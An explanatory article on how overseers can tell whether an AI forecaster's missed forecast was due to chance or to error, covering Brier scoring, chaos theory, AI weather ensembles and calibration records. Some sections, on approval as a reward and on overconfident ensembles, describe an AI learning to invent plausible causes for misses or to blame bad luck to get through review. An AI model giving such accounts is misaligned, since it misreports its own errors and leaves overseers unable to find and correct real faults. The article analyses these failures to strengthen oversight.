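# Overseeing AI forecasters when a missed forecast was due to chance

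## Missed forecasts and the overseer's task

An AI forecaster is a computer system that estimates how likely a future event is, usually as a probability. Its overseer is the person or group who evaluates its forecasts and explanations, and this evaluation serves as the AI's reward in training. Forecasts are difficult to evaluate when the less likely outcome happens. If the AI gives a 20% chance of rain and it rains, the forecast may have been as good as anyone could have made it, or the AI may have got something wrong. The overseer has to decide which is true, but can't tell from the rain alone.

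Suppose the organisers of an outdoor concert ask an AI forecaster about the chance of heavy rain. The AI runs a weather model 50 times from slightly different starting points (meteorologists call this set of runs an ensemble). Heavy rain reaches the site in 10 of the runs, so the AI gives a 20% chance. The concert goes ahead and it rains heavily. The forecast is a miss, meaning that it gave the actual outcome a probability below one half. The overseer asks the AI what went wrong, which presupposes that the AI made a mistake.

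The AI could give a chance explanation. It would say that the storm's track depended on atmospheric differences nobody could have measured, so 20% was the right figure given what anyone could know, and the one-in-five outcome happened. Or it could give a causal story, which names a specific cause the forecaster should have weighed differently. Here it would say that it underrated an unusually warm sea, which fed the storm. Either could be true. Tiny differences in the atmosphere grow into large ones as weather develops, and a weather model that handles a warm sea badly will do so in all 50 runs, which would make 10 in 50 a poor estimate from the start.

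Chance explains a missed forecast only if the uncertainty was irreducible, meaning that no available measurement or method could have removed it before the outcome. Uncertainty is always irreducible relative to a stated body of information. One more weather buoy in the right place might have raised the forecast from 20% to 70%, but if there was no such buoy, the AI could not have used its data.

No experiment seems to have combined a working AI forecaster, a miss that was due to chance, and an overseer whose approval trains the system. Researchers have measured parts of this situation, and the accuracy of AI forecasters is one of the better-measured parts.

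### How good AI forecasters are now

Weather forecasting can rely on physical models, but most systems now called AI forecasters are large language models (LLMs), like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that forecast elections, wars, prices and company news. In the usual design, described in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), a developer wraps the model in a "scaffold", a program that takes it through a long research process with prompts, tools and advice about when to hand off sub-tasks. The research can be very thorough. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that one such agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single tournament question.

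That question came from the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines on the forecasting platform Metaculus. On 20 August 2026, with the summer contest still running, AI systems held first place and five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with one of the companies that build these systems, compares such results to exhibition matches and does not treat them as proof of equality. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, October 2026) reported that AI systems finished first and second in September, the first time an AI had won the Cup.

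FutureEval is a stricter comparison, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots cannot copy them, and on yes-or-no questions it uses each team's median forecast. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals finished ahead by 0.26 points per question. That gap could easily be due to chance, since two equally good teams would show a gap at least that large about 94% of the time (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been 20.03 points. Even in summer 2026, though, four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

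ForecastBench, the third main measure, comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's president is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who gave the name "superforecasters" to a small group of people with unusually good records. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports these scores on ForecastBench's accuracy index: 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and a little over 61 for LLMs with no special tuning. An infallible forecaster would score 100 and one who answered 50% to everything would score 50, so even the best forecasters, human or machine, score closer to the second than to the first.

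That near-tie has serious caveats. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the two sides answered different questions and the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, acknowledges this and describes the result as parity because the margins of error overlap heavily. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* is harsher. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has a stake in the answer, but it raises the specific objection that nobody has explored whether the top systems forecast independently or mostly repackage prices from prediction markets. *The copier line* adds to that worry by reporting that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they had seen, and none demonstrably beat it.

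The copying objection also applies to explanations. If a system bases its forecast mostly on a market price, a sensible paragraph about troop movements or sea temperatures still doesn't describe where the forecast came from.

Even with these doubts, an overseer with ordinary forecasting skill is now probably a worse forecaster than the AI under review, so the overseer cannot check the AI's forecast just by redoing it. The tests above also cover only questions of the form "will this happen?". To explain a miss, the AI has to answer a causal question, such as whether a better treatment of the sea would have changed the forecast. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, judges that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?"),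 they did significantly worse, and the experts Alexander spoke to thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters on such questions. An excellent forecasting record is therefore weak evidence that an AI explains its misses well.

### Why overseers ask for reasons

A number alone is often enough, as when people carry umbrellas because of weather forecasts they could not reconstruct. A reader made this point in reply to *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting*, a 2024 essay by a founder of the forecasting company FutureSearch, and added that reasons take a lot of work to produce and that some of the demand for them comes from distrust of the forecasts. The essay argues that the reasons and models behind a forecast are often worth more than the forecast, and that their absence puts off academics, journalists and executives. De Neufville argues, more practically, that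 decision-makers need to know what would make the outcome more or less likely, which they cannot learn from a single probability.

An overseer also has reason to ask why a forecast missed in order to fix the forecaster. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of eleven Metaculus analyses, reports that 66% of the winning bot makers in the autumn 2025 tournament reviewed their bots' logs or worst misses by hand. Several caught bugs this way, such as confused dates or wrong units. One leading bot had lost 80 points on a single question because of a units bug. A miss like that has a real cause, which only someone who asks why it happened will find.

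AI forecasters write down some of their reasons before the outcome is known. The standard Metaculus prompt has the model write down the time remaining, the outcome if nothing changes, one scenario for each answer and a rationale before it states a probability. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes the reasoning of three commercial AI forecasters beside their numbers. But an AI explains a miss after it knows what happened, so it can fit the explanation to the result. Harford remarks that experts and LLMs "share a talent for plausible self-justification", and he sees testable predictions as a way to get past it. That works much better for the number than for the explanation that follows a miss, because no later event would settle whether the warm sea was to blame.

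### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with the outcome coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The concert forecast scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. Had the day stayed dry, it would have scored (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. A forecaster who says 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time, and LSE's *Who is the better forecaster, humans or generative AI?* (2023) used that as its no-information benchmark when it compared GPT-4 with a human crowd. (The humans won, which gives some idea of how fast things have moved.)

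On the face of it, then, 0.64 is a terrible score, far worse than a coin-tosser's. To see how much of it the forecaster could have avoided, let *p* be the true probability of rain given the available information, and *q* the probability that the forecaster states. With probability *p* it rains and the score is (1 − *q*)². With probability 1 − *p* it stays dry and the score is *q*². The expected score is

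*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p* − 2*pq* + *q*²

and adding and subtracting *p*² turns this into

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The second term is the penalty for stating the wrong probability, and it is zero when *q* = *p*. The first term does not depend on *q*, so it remains even for a perfect forecaster. Its maximum is 0.25, when *p* = 0.5. Only better information can reduce it, by changing *p*.

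When the true chance of rain is 20%, the first term is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Here is how four different forecasts would fare:

| Stated chance of rain | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The honest forecast of 20% has the best expected score. But if it rains, the forecasters who said 40% and 50% score much better, and the one who said 50%, who knew nothing, scores best. An overseer who judges by that one day will prefer the wrong forecaster.

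The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster expects its best score when it states the probability it believes. Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property, such as scoring by the distance between forecast and outcome without squaring it. If a forecaster believes there is a 20% chance of rain and states a probability *q*, the expected distance is 0.2(1 − *q*) + 0.8*q* = 0.2 + 0.6*q*. This is smallest at *q* = 0, so the forecaster would do best by saying that rain is impossible.

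A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as its stated probabilities imply. If it gives a 20% chance of rain 100 times, it should rain about 20 times, and each of those would look like a miss. A forecaster with far fewer misses would be overstating the chance of rain. But a well-calibrated forecaster may still not be useful, because somebody who looked up how often it rains in that town and gave the same figure every day would be well calibrated and could never tell the organisers which weekend to choose.

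The formula also limits what an overseer can learn from an average score. ForecastBench's 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097, which a forecaster would get by missing the outcome by 0.311 on every question. A perfect forecaster would expect nearly the same score on questions where the less likely outcome had a true probability of 11%, and so would a mediocre forecaster on easier questions. Outside simulations, nobody knows the true probability *p*, so the overseer cannot say how much of the score is due to chance and how much to error.

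### How approval becomes a reward

Developers can train the number directly on outcomes, and *AI forecasting in 2026* describes several models whose makers did so using questions that had already resolved. An explanation has no outcome to train on, so developers commonly use human approval instead, as they do for other open-ended text. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people read two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. The developer uses many of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how much a person would like an answer and give it a score. The developer then adjusts the first model to produce high-scoring answers more often. The choices don't include people's reasons, but those reasons affect what the training favours. If overseers choose the warm-sea explanation because they have checked the sea temperatures,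 the training favours explanations that survive checking. If they choose it because it is concrete and satisfying, the training favours explanations with those qualities, whether or not the sea had anything to do with the rain.

That last step is an inference from how the method works. It does not establish how often overseers approve of false explanations after a miss, or how strongly an AI would respond if they did.

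### The two mistakes an overseer can make

An overseer can mistakenly reward an AI for inventing a cause for a missed forecast. Suppose the 20% forecast was right, but the overseer approves of the explanation about the warm sea. If the AI or its developers act on that explanation, the AI might forecast 40% on similar days. Its expected Brier score on those days would then worsen from 0.16 to 0.20, and the organisers would cancel concerts they should have held.

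The opposite mistake is to accept chance as an excuse for a real error. Suppose the sea temperatures were available, and an AI that used them properly would have said 40%. The overseer accepts the explanation that the storm was unpredictable, so the AI keeps saying 20%. Its expected score on such days is 0.28 instead of 0.24, which is 0.04 worse per forecast, the same loss as before. But the AI learns a different lesson about explanations, that blaming bad luck gets it through a review, and the next units bug may go uncorrected as a result.

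An overseer who always accepts chance as the explanation for a missed forecast will never find a bug, but one who never accepts it will look for errors that don't exist. If a forecaster correctly gives 100 events a 20% chance each, about 20 of them will happen without any error on its part. The overseer therefore has to distinguish misses due to chance from misses due to error, and a single outcome is weak evidence for doing so. For example, if it rains on a concert after a forecast of 20%, the rain does little to show whether the forecast should have been 40%, since rain was quite possible at either probability.

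In the summer of 2026, Alexander reports, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven mathematics problems with a million-dollar prize, before the end of the year. AI solved one. Alexander places this in a run of forecasts that underestimated AI progress, though he notes that some experts see no problem with the forecasting. Events given a 5% chance should happen about once in twenty tries, so one such miss proves little by itself. A run of misses in the same direction is stronger evidence against the forecasters, but these forecasts were not independent, and a single surprise about the pace of AI could have caused many of the misses.

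## How small differences at the start lead to missed forecasts

A weather forecaster could know exactly how the atmosphere changes from one hour to the next and still miss, because forecasts start from measurements that are never perfect, and a slight error at the start grows until the forecast is no better than a guess. Scientists call this property sensitivity to initial conditions. In many other systems, slight measurement errors hardly matter. For example, a small error in the Moon's position tonight causes only a small error in predicting the next eclipse. The atmosphere's sensitivity is the main reason to take seriously the claim that a weather forecast missed by chance.

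### Lorenz's three equations

Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, discovered the effect by accident. He wanted to repeat part of a computer simulation of the weather and typed in .506 where the computer had used .506127. The rounding changed the number by about one part in 4,000. The new run produced a very different forecast, as Science News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years* recounts.

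Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, found the same behaviour in a much simpler system, a layer of fluid heated from below. He described it with three equations for the strength of the circulating motion, the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and how unevenly the temperature changes with height. The equations are deterministic, meaning that the same starting values always lead to the same future. Even so, the computed flow kept reversing direction at irregular intervals, and every solution was unstable, so a slightly different start would eventually produce a different flow.

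Lorenz noticed that each peak in the third variable almost fixed the height of the next peak, and he reduced that relation to a rule simple enough to work by hand. Take a number between 0 and 1. If it is below ½, double it. If it is above ½, double it and subtract the result from 2. Then repeat. Here are two sequences that start 0.001 apart:

| Step | Starting at 0.300 | Starting at 0.301 | Difference |
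|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.301 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.602 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.400 | 0.368 | 0.032 |
| 7 | 0.400 | 0.528 | 0.128 |
| 9 | 0.400 | 0.112 | 0.288 |

The difference doubles at every step until step 7, when the two numbers fall on opposite sides of ½. After that, the sequences bear little resemblance to each other. "Exponential growth" here means that *k* steps multiply the difference by 2 to the power *k*, as long as the difference stays small.

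Lorenz concluded that, for the atmosphere, "prediction of the sufficiently distant future is impossible by any method" unless forecasters know its present state exactly. He could not say whether "sufficiently distant" meant a few days or a few centuries.

### How far ahead a forecast can reach

If an error starts at size δ₀ and grows exponentially, its size after *t* days is δ₀e^(λ*t*). The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some limit Δ. Solving for the time at which that happens gives the forecast horizon:

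*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

Here *T* is the horizon in days, δ₀ is the error at the start, Δ is the largest error the user can tolerate, and λ is the growth rate per day (the largest Lyapunov exponent). The error doubles every ln 2/λ days.

In a 1972 talk, *Predictability*, Lorenz estimated that small errors in large weather patterns double in about three days, which makes λ about 0.231 per day. Suppose the temperature at the start is wrong by 0.5°C and the forecast is useless once it is wrong by 4°C. The error can grow eightfold, so *T* = ln(8)/0.231, or 9 days. Now halve the starting error to 0.25°C. The error can grow sixteenfold, and *T* = ln(16)/0.231, or 12 days. Halving the error has bought one doubling time, three days, and it would buy the same three days from any other starting error. Instruments a thousand times better would add about 30 days. (The formula only holds while errors are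 small. Lorenz noted that their growth slows as they get larger.)

The formula sets no final limit on how far ahead a forecaster could see with good enough measurements. In 1969 Lorenz proposed that the atmosphere does have such a limit. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, quotes the central claim of Lorenz's paper, that two almost identical states will come to differ as much as two states picked at random, within a time that "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

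The argument depends on errors growing faster in small features than in large ones. Lorenz estimated in his talk that errors in fine detail, such as the positions of individual clouds, double in hours or less. After a day or so, those errors start to spoil the forecast of the larger pattern. Palmer, a climate physicist, gives the example of a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and gives good forecasts for 7 days. Using a bigger computer to halve the size of the boxes adds only 3.5 days, because errors in the finer detail grow twice as fast. Halving the boxes again adds 1.75 days. Each further halving adds half as much as the one before, so the model can never give good forecasts beyond 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 14 days.

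The factor of ½ is only an example. The real factor depends on how the wind's energy is divided between large and small motions. *Upscale and downscale error growth* (2017), a set of slides from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), gives the calculation. If energy falls off as *k* to the power −*p*, where *k* is the wavenumber (larger for smaller features), the time an error needs to spread to features twice as large is proportional to *k* to the power (*p* − 3)/2. If *p* is 3, every stage takes equally long, the total has no limit, and better measurements always help. If *p* is 5/3, each stage takes about 0.63 times as long as the stage for features twice the size, and the total can't exceed about 2.7 times the longest stage. Nastrom and Gage used aircraft measurements to report in 1985 that the atmosphere's *p* changes from about 3 to about 5/3 for features smaller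 than a few hundred kilometres.

A finite horizon is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it comes from theory and simulation. Rotunno and Snyder (2008), in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, note that scientists accept the theory more widely than the model behind it, which combined equations for two-dimensional flow with an energy spectrum that critics thought did not belong with them. Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the full equations of fluid motion have such a horizon.

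### Turning error growth into a probability

Observations are always consistent with many possible starting states. In *A look at some details of the growth of initial uncertainties*, Lorenz (2005) measures this uncertainty by how far those states typically lie from their average. An ensemble forecast runs a model from a sample of these states, and the share of runs with each outcome becomes the forecast probability of that outcome.

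The doubling rule shows why this gives a sensible probability even though the rule contains no chance. Suppose a forecaster has to say how likely the number is to be above ½ after seven steps. The instrument reads 0.300 but may be off by up to 0.001, so the true start is between 0.299 and 0.301, with every value in that range equally likely. Seven doublings make the range 128 times as wide, and the number ends up between 0.272 and 0.528. The part above ½ is 0.028 wide out of a total of 0.256, or about 11%. A forecaster who knows the rule perfectly should say 11%. If the true start happens to be 0.301, the number ends at 0.528 and the forecast is a miss, although nobody has made a mistake.

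Nobody can do this calculation for the atmosphere, so meteorologists estimate the probability by counting runs, typically 50 according to Palmer. Depending on the weather, the runs may stay close together for a long time or separate quickly, so meteorologists can tell from the ensemble in advance whether a forecast is risky. Fifty runs give only a rough probability, though. If the true chance is 20%, the share of runs will typically be off by about 6 percentage points, since √(0.2 × 0.8/50) is 0.057.

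After a miss, an AI forecaster that honestly attributes it to chance can report how widely the runs spread and what share of them gave each outcome. Sometimes it can also report the small difference at the start that led to different outcomes. In the number example, every start above 0.30078 leads to a final value above ½, and the difference between 0.30078 and 0.300 was too small for the instrument to detect.

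It is much harder to show which starting difference mattered in a real weather forecast. A weather model has millions of variables, so if 10 runs out of 50 produce rain, some difference in their starting states will separate them from the other 40 by coincidence. To show that one difference mattered, the forecaster would have to change it alone and run the model again. Even a difference that passes this test is not a cause the forecaster should have weighed differently. Lorenz similarly pointed out that if one flap of a butterfly's wings can cause a tornado, so can its other flaps and those of millions of other butterflies, and any of them could just as well prevent one. He suggested that tiny disturbances change the order in which tornadoes occur but not how often they occur. The overseer therefore learns more from the share of runs that produced rain than from an explanation that singles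 out one small difference.

In some AI ensembles, the runs differ even though they all start from the same state. GenCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, builds each run from fresh random noise. In *GenCast*, Price and colleagues (2023) started every run from exactly the same state, and the accuracy scores barely changed. One such run can predict rain and another no rain only because the computer drew different random numbers. The share of runs with rain may still be an excellent estimate of the probability of rain, but the difference between the runs doesn't correspond to any physical event.

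### Whether AI weather models reproduce the growth

Traditional weather models solve equations for the motion of air. Most AI weather models instead learn from about 40 years of reconstructed past weather, and their training doesn't force small errors to grow as they do in nature.

In *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* (2023), Selz and Craig tested an AI weather model, Pangu-Weather. They shrank the usual uncertainty in the starting state by a factor of 1,000. These tiny differences grew very fast in a physics-based model but not in Pangu-Weather.

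Pangu-Weather is now an old model. Selz and Craig's wider 2026 test, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, covers six AI models, including GenCast and NeuralGCM, a hybrid that combines physical equations with a neural network. Each model made five runs from 26 June 2021, a day with strong storms over North America, again with starting differences a thousandth of the normal size. The scientists measured how far the winds in the five runs drifted apart, using a quantity based on squared wind differences. In the most detailed physics-based simulation, this quantity grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mostly where it was raining.

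No AI model reproduced this consistently. Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no fast growth, and their behaviour implied that better measurements could extend forecasts without limit. GraphCast, FourCastNet, NeuralGCM and GenCast showed some fast growth, but it came from numerical noise scattered over the globe and was unrelated to rain. In FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, it disappeared when Selz and Craig used a different type of processor. The physics-based model's results implied a limit of 12 to 13 days, however small the starting error.

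But these differences were far smaller than the errors in any real forecast. After about two days, the differences grew at similar rates in the AI and physics-based models, and Selz and Craig see no sign so far that the missing effect harms everyday forecasts. They say it might in rare situations, such as heavy storms over a continent, where small-scale errors may matter more.

Other scientists have tested AI ensembles with normal-sized uncertainty. Hisu Kim, Jin-Ho Yoon and colleagues examined a year of GenCast forecasts for 2021. According to *Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, a summary of their 2026 study, the runs spread realistically for large features such as typhoons, but below about 400 kilometres the variation looked like random noise. GenCast still did very well on standard accuracy measures. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*,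 compared four AI ensembles, again from 26 June 2021, and found a similar weakness at small scales. Errors moved from small features to large ones as they should, but the models poorly reproduced the rapid early growth of small-scale errors.

Selz and Craig suspect that such accurate models lack this growth because of their training data, reconstructed weather with errors much larger than the tiny differences in the test. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, also attribute it to the data, but blame their coarseness. They trained 12 neural networks of identical design on a simulated system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast well and lacked the fast growth. A network trained on the full data had the fast growth, but its forecasts were about seven times worse.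 The simulated data contained no observation errors, so such errors can't be the whole explanation. Pangu-Weather showed the same trade-off. Its 24-hour version had no fast growth and gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while its one-hour version had something like the fast growth and gave useful forecasts for 2.0 days.

An AI weather model may thus forecast well partly because it leaves out the process that would let chance explain a miss. Suppose Pangu-Weather forecasts a dry day, it rains, and the system's explanation is that a disturbance too small to measure made the difference. That may be true, but the model's own runs are no evidence for it, since disturbances that small hardly grow in them. If a model also understates the growth of normal-sized errors, its runs stay too close together, so it gives, say, a 2% chance to events that should get 20% and then attributes the resulting misses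 to bad luck. *Swift* (2025) names insensitivity to small changes at the start as one obstacle to building reliable ensembles from GraphCast and FourCastNet.

This conclusion about explanations is an inference, because the tests measured error growth, not what systems told overseers. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also warn that an AI model isn't necessarily wrong when it disagrees with a physics-based model, since physics-based models have flaws too. But if an AI weather model attributes a missed forecast to chance, an overseer should want support from outside that model, such as runs of a physics-based model or a long record of good calibration.

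### Songs, school grades and evictions

Most questions in forecasting tournaments are about people, and nobody has equations for social events such as elections. Still, good evidence shows that small early differences can decide social outcomes. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) provides the best of it, from an online music market.

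The experimenters recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands to hear, rate and download. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The experimenters randomly assigned the others to one of eight separate "worlds", where participants also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero in every world.

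Different songs won in different worlds, so quality alone did not decide success. The gap between hits and flops was larger in the worlds with visible counts, and a song's share of downloads varied more from world to world than between groups who chose independently. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment that listed the songs in order of popularity. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. In the *New York Times* in 2007, Watts gave the example of "Lockdown", by 52metro, which ranked 26th among people who chose independently, first in one of the eight worlds and 40th in another.

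A forecaster who gave "Lockdown" a small chance of coming first would have missed badly in the world where it won, and people could easily have explained the win afterwards by its catchy chorus. The other worlds, which resemble replays of the same history, show that such an explanation would have accounted for little. Early downloads attracted later ones, so a few people's early choices could have large effects.

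The Fragile Families Challenge gives a less clear-cut result. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg, Kindel et al., 2020) reports how 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for 15-year-olds and their families, including school grades, material hardship and eviction. The data covered 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables collected between the child's birth and age 9. The teams received the age-15 outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers judged the final predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had never seen.

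The best predictions were poor. For material hardship and grades, their squared errors were about 20% smaller than those from predicting the average for every family. For the other four outcomes, the improvement was about 5%. Complex machine-learning methods did only slightly better than a simple regression with four variables, three about the mother at the child's birth and one from when the child was 9.

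This result does not establish a butterfly effect in human lives. Sensitivity to small differences would produce low accuracy, but so would missing data. The surveys may have missed something important and measurable, such as a helpful neighbour or an illness. Four thousand families may also be too few to learn from.

The weather case applies only partly to social events. The music market shows that a social system can amplify small early differences, at least when people can see and copy each other's choices. But no one has measured how long such differences take to double in elections or wars, and no one can run a trusted model of a country from 50 slightly different starting states. Asking an LLM the same question 50 times is not a substitute, because the spread of its answers reflects variation in the model, not in the world. An AI that attributes a missed election forecast to chance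 can therefore cite far less evidence than is available for a missed weather forecast, even if chance was the cause.

### What "irreducible" means

Lorenz's three equations are deterministic, so anyone who knew the starting values exactly could compute the outcome. A critic could fairly object that "irreducible chance" is just another name for poor measurement, and better data do reduce what looked like chance. Suppose, in the number example, that the instrument had been accurate to 0.0005 instead of 0.001, and had read 0.301. The final value would then lie between 0.464 and 0.592, and the chance of ending above ½ would be 72%, compared with 11% for the less accurate instrument and its reading of 0.300. The true starting value, 0.301, and the outcome were the same in both cases.

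"Irreducible" describes a forecast made with particular information. As Lorenz (1975) explained, if observations can't show which starting state is the true one, there is no basis for saying which later state will follow. With the cruder instrument, nobody could have given a better forecast than 11%. A forecaster who said 72% every time that instrument read 0.300 would have been badly wrong over the long run.

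Chance is a defensible explanation for a missed forecast, but quite a narrow one. Better observation could reduce most of the uncertainty in today's weather forecasts. Lorenz said in 1972 that forecast errors came mainly from gaps in observing large weather patterns and from imperfect models, and less from fine detail. Durran and Gingrich (2014) reached a similar view from simulations of two winter storms, where errors in the largest features dominated from the start. Sidik (2023), in *AI meets its match*, reports that measurement error is still so large that the butterfly effect hardly matters by comparison. Earlier work that Selz and Craig cite estimates that starting errors would have to fall to about a tenth of their present size before the butterfly effect dominated. An AI that blames a missed five-day forecast on the butterfly effect is therefore probably wrong about the mechanism,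 since an error in measuring a large weather system is more likely. If no observation available that day could have corrected the error, it was still irreducible at the time, though it may be reducible in ten years.

How far ahead a forecast is useful depends on the method as well as the measurements. The one-hour and 24-hour versions of Pangu-Weather were trained on the same archive, but the one-hour version was useful for 2.0 days and the 24-hour version for 9.3. Someone who had only the one-hour version might attribute a miss on day five to chance, even though the 24-hour version was still useful at that range. Lundberg and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction for social science in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They interviewed 40 families from the Fragile Families study and separated two kinds of error. One would remain even if researchers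 knew the average outcome for everyone with the same recorded characteristics, and the other arises because researchers have to estimate that average from limited data.

When an AI forecaster attributes a miss to chance, its explanation is incomplete unless the AI also states which observations and methods were available, and by what time. If it states them only after the miss, it can leave out a buoy report it failed to read, and its error will look like bad luck. Recording the available data before the outcome is known would prevent this.

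## Telling bad luck from a bad forecast

### What one miss shows

Suppose the AI gives a 20% chance of rain for the concert, and the overseer is 90% sure that forecast is sound, which is odds of 9 to 1. The alternative is that the AI mishandled the data and should have said 60%. Then it rains. Rain was three times as likely if the right figure was 60%, so by Bayes' rule the overseer divides the odds by three, which gives 3 to 1. The overseer should now be 75% sure the forecast was sound. The miss justifies a second look, but bad luck is still the more likely explanation.

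How strongly the rain suggests a bad forecast depends on which error the overseer has in mind. If the AI should have said 30% instead of 20%, the rain favours error by only 1.5 to 1, and the odds that the forecast was sound fall from 9 to 1 to 6 to 1. Even if a competent forecaster would have been certain of rain, the rain favours error by only 5 to 1, because 1 divided by 0.2 is 5. When an event happens after a forecast of *q*, it can favour an alternative by at most 1/*q*, so a miss is much better evidence of error when the forecast was confident. For a forecast of 1%, the limit is 100 to 1, and if the right figure might have been 20%, the miss favours error by 20 to 1, which is enough to overturn odds of 9 to 1.

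*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives the example of a fair die. The best forecast for a six is about 0.167, but the outcome can only be 0 or 1. Nobody blames the forecaster when a six comes up, because everyone knows the odds before the throw. An overseer knows much less about an AI's weather forecasts, so they usually have to base the starting odds of 9 to 1 on the AI's record.

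The overseer should also check that the miss really happened. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites an error rate of 1% to 5% when developers use an AI search tool to decide how questions turned out. Suppose the rate is 3%, and an AI correctly gives each of 1,000 events a 98% chance. About 20 of the events don't happen, and the tool records about 19 of those correctly. Of the 980 that do happen, it wrongly records about 29 as misses, so most of the AI's apparent misses are recording errors.

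### What a record shows

Suppose an AI gives an 80% probability to each of 100 independent events. If those probabilities are correct, about 20 of the forecasts will miss. The standard deviation is √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4, and the number of misses will be between 12 and 28 about 97% of the time. Chance alone would produce 32 or more misses in about one of every 300 such sets of forecasts, so an overseer who sees 32 has good reason to suspect the AI's probabilities are wrong.

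An overseer can't tell from the record which of the 32 misses were errors, and asking which ones were is slightly confused. If the right figure was 68%, the forecast of 80% was wrong all 100 times, including the 68 times the event happened. An overseer who reviews only the misses will overlook most of the bad forecasts.

A hundred forecasts can also be too few to reveal overconfidence. Suppose the overseer investigates whenever there are 29 or more misses, which happens to a sound forecaster 2% of the time. An AI that says 80% when it should say 70% will average 30 misses, but more than a third of the time it will have fewer than 29. With 400 forecasts and the same false alarm rate, the overseer would catch it over 99% of the time.

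These figures assume that the events are independent, and many are not. Paleka and colleagues give the example of someone in September 2024 who forecasts American politics and economics in 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election, so one surprise can produce dozens of misses. Even a correlation of 0.1 between any two of the 100 outcomes raises the standard deviation from 4 to √(16 × (1 + 99 × 0.1)), or about 13. Then 32 misses are less than one standard deviation above average, and the record provides about as much evidence as nine independent forecasts.

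Luck can also make a bad forecaster look good. A forecaster who treats one candidate's victory as certain, and bases every other forecast on it, will look brilliant about half the time if the election is a toss-up. An honest forecaster who averages over both outcomes will rarely come first. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters from several starting dates, so that the same election can't decide all the test results.

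### Splitting the Brier score

The expected-score formula separates chance from error only if the true probability is available, which it usually isn't. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a split of the Brier score that uses only forecasts and outcomes. Sort the forecasts into groups by stated probability. Let *f* be the probability stated in a group, *o* the share of events in that group that happened, and *b* the share of all events that happened. Then

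Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

where reliability is the average of (*f* − *o*)² over all forecasts, resolution is the average of (*o* − *b*)², and uncertainty is *b*(1 − *b*). (The name "reliability" is unfortunate, since a high value is bad.)

Here is a record of 200 rain forecasts:

| Stated chance of rain | Forecasts | Days with rain | Share with rain |
|---|---|---|---|
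| 10% | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 70% | 100 | 60 | 60% |

It rained on 80 of the 200 days, so *b* is 0.4 and uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Both stated probabilities were off by 0.1, so reliability is 0.01. The share of rainy days in each group was 0.2 away from the overall share, so resolution is 0.04. The Brier score is 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.21.

Reliability measures an error that the forecaster could correct without learning anything new about the weather, by saying 20% instead of 10% and 60% instead of 70%. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separated rainy days from dry ones. Uncertainty depends only on how often it rained.

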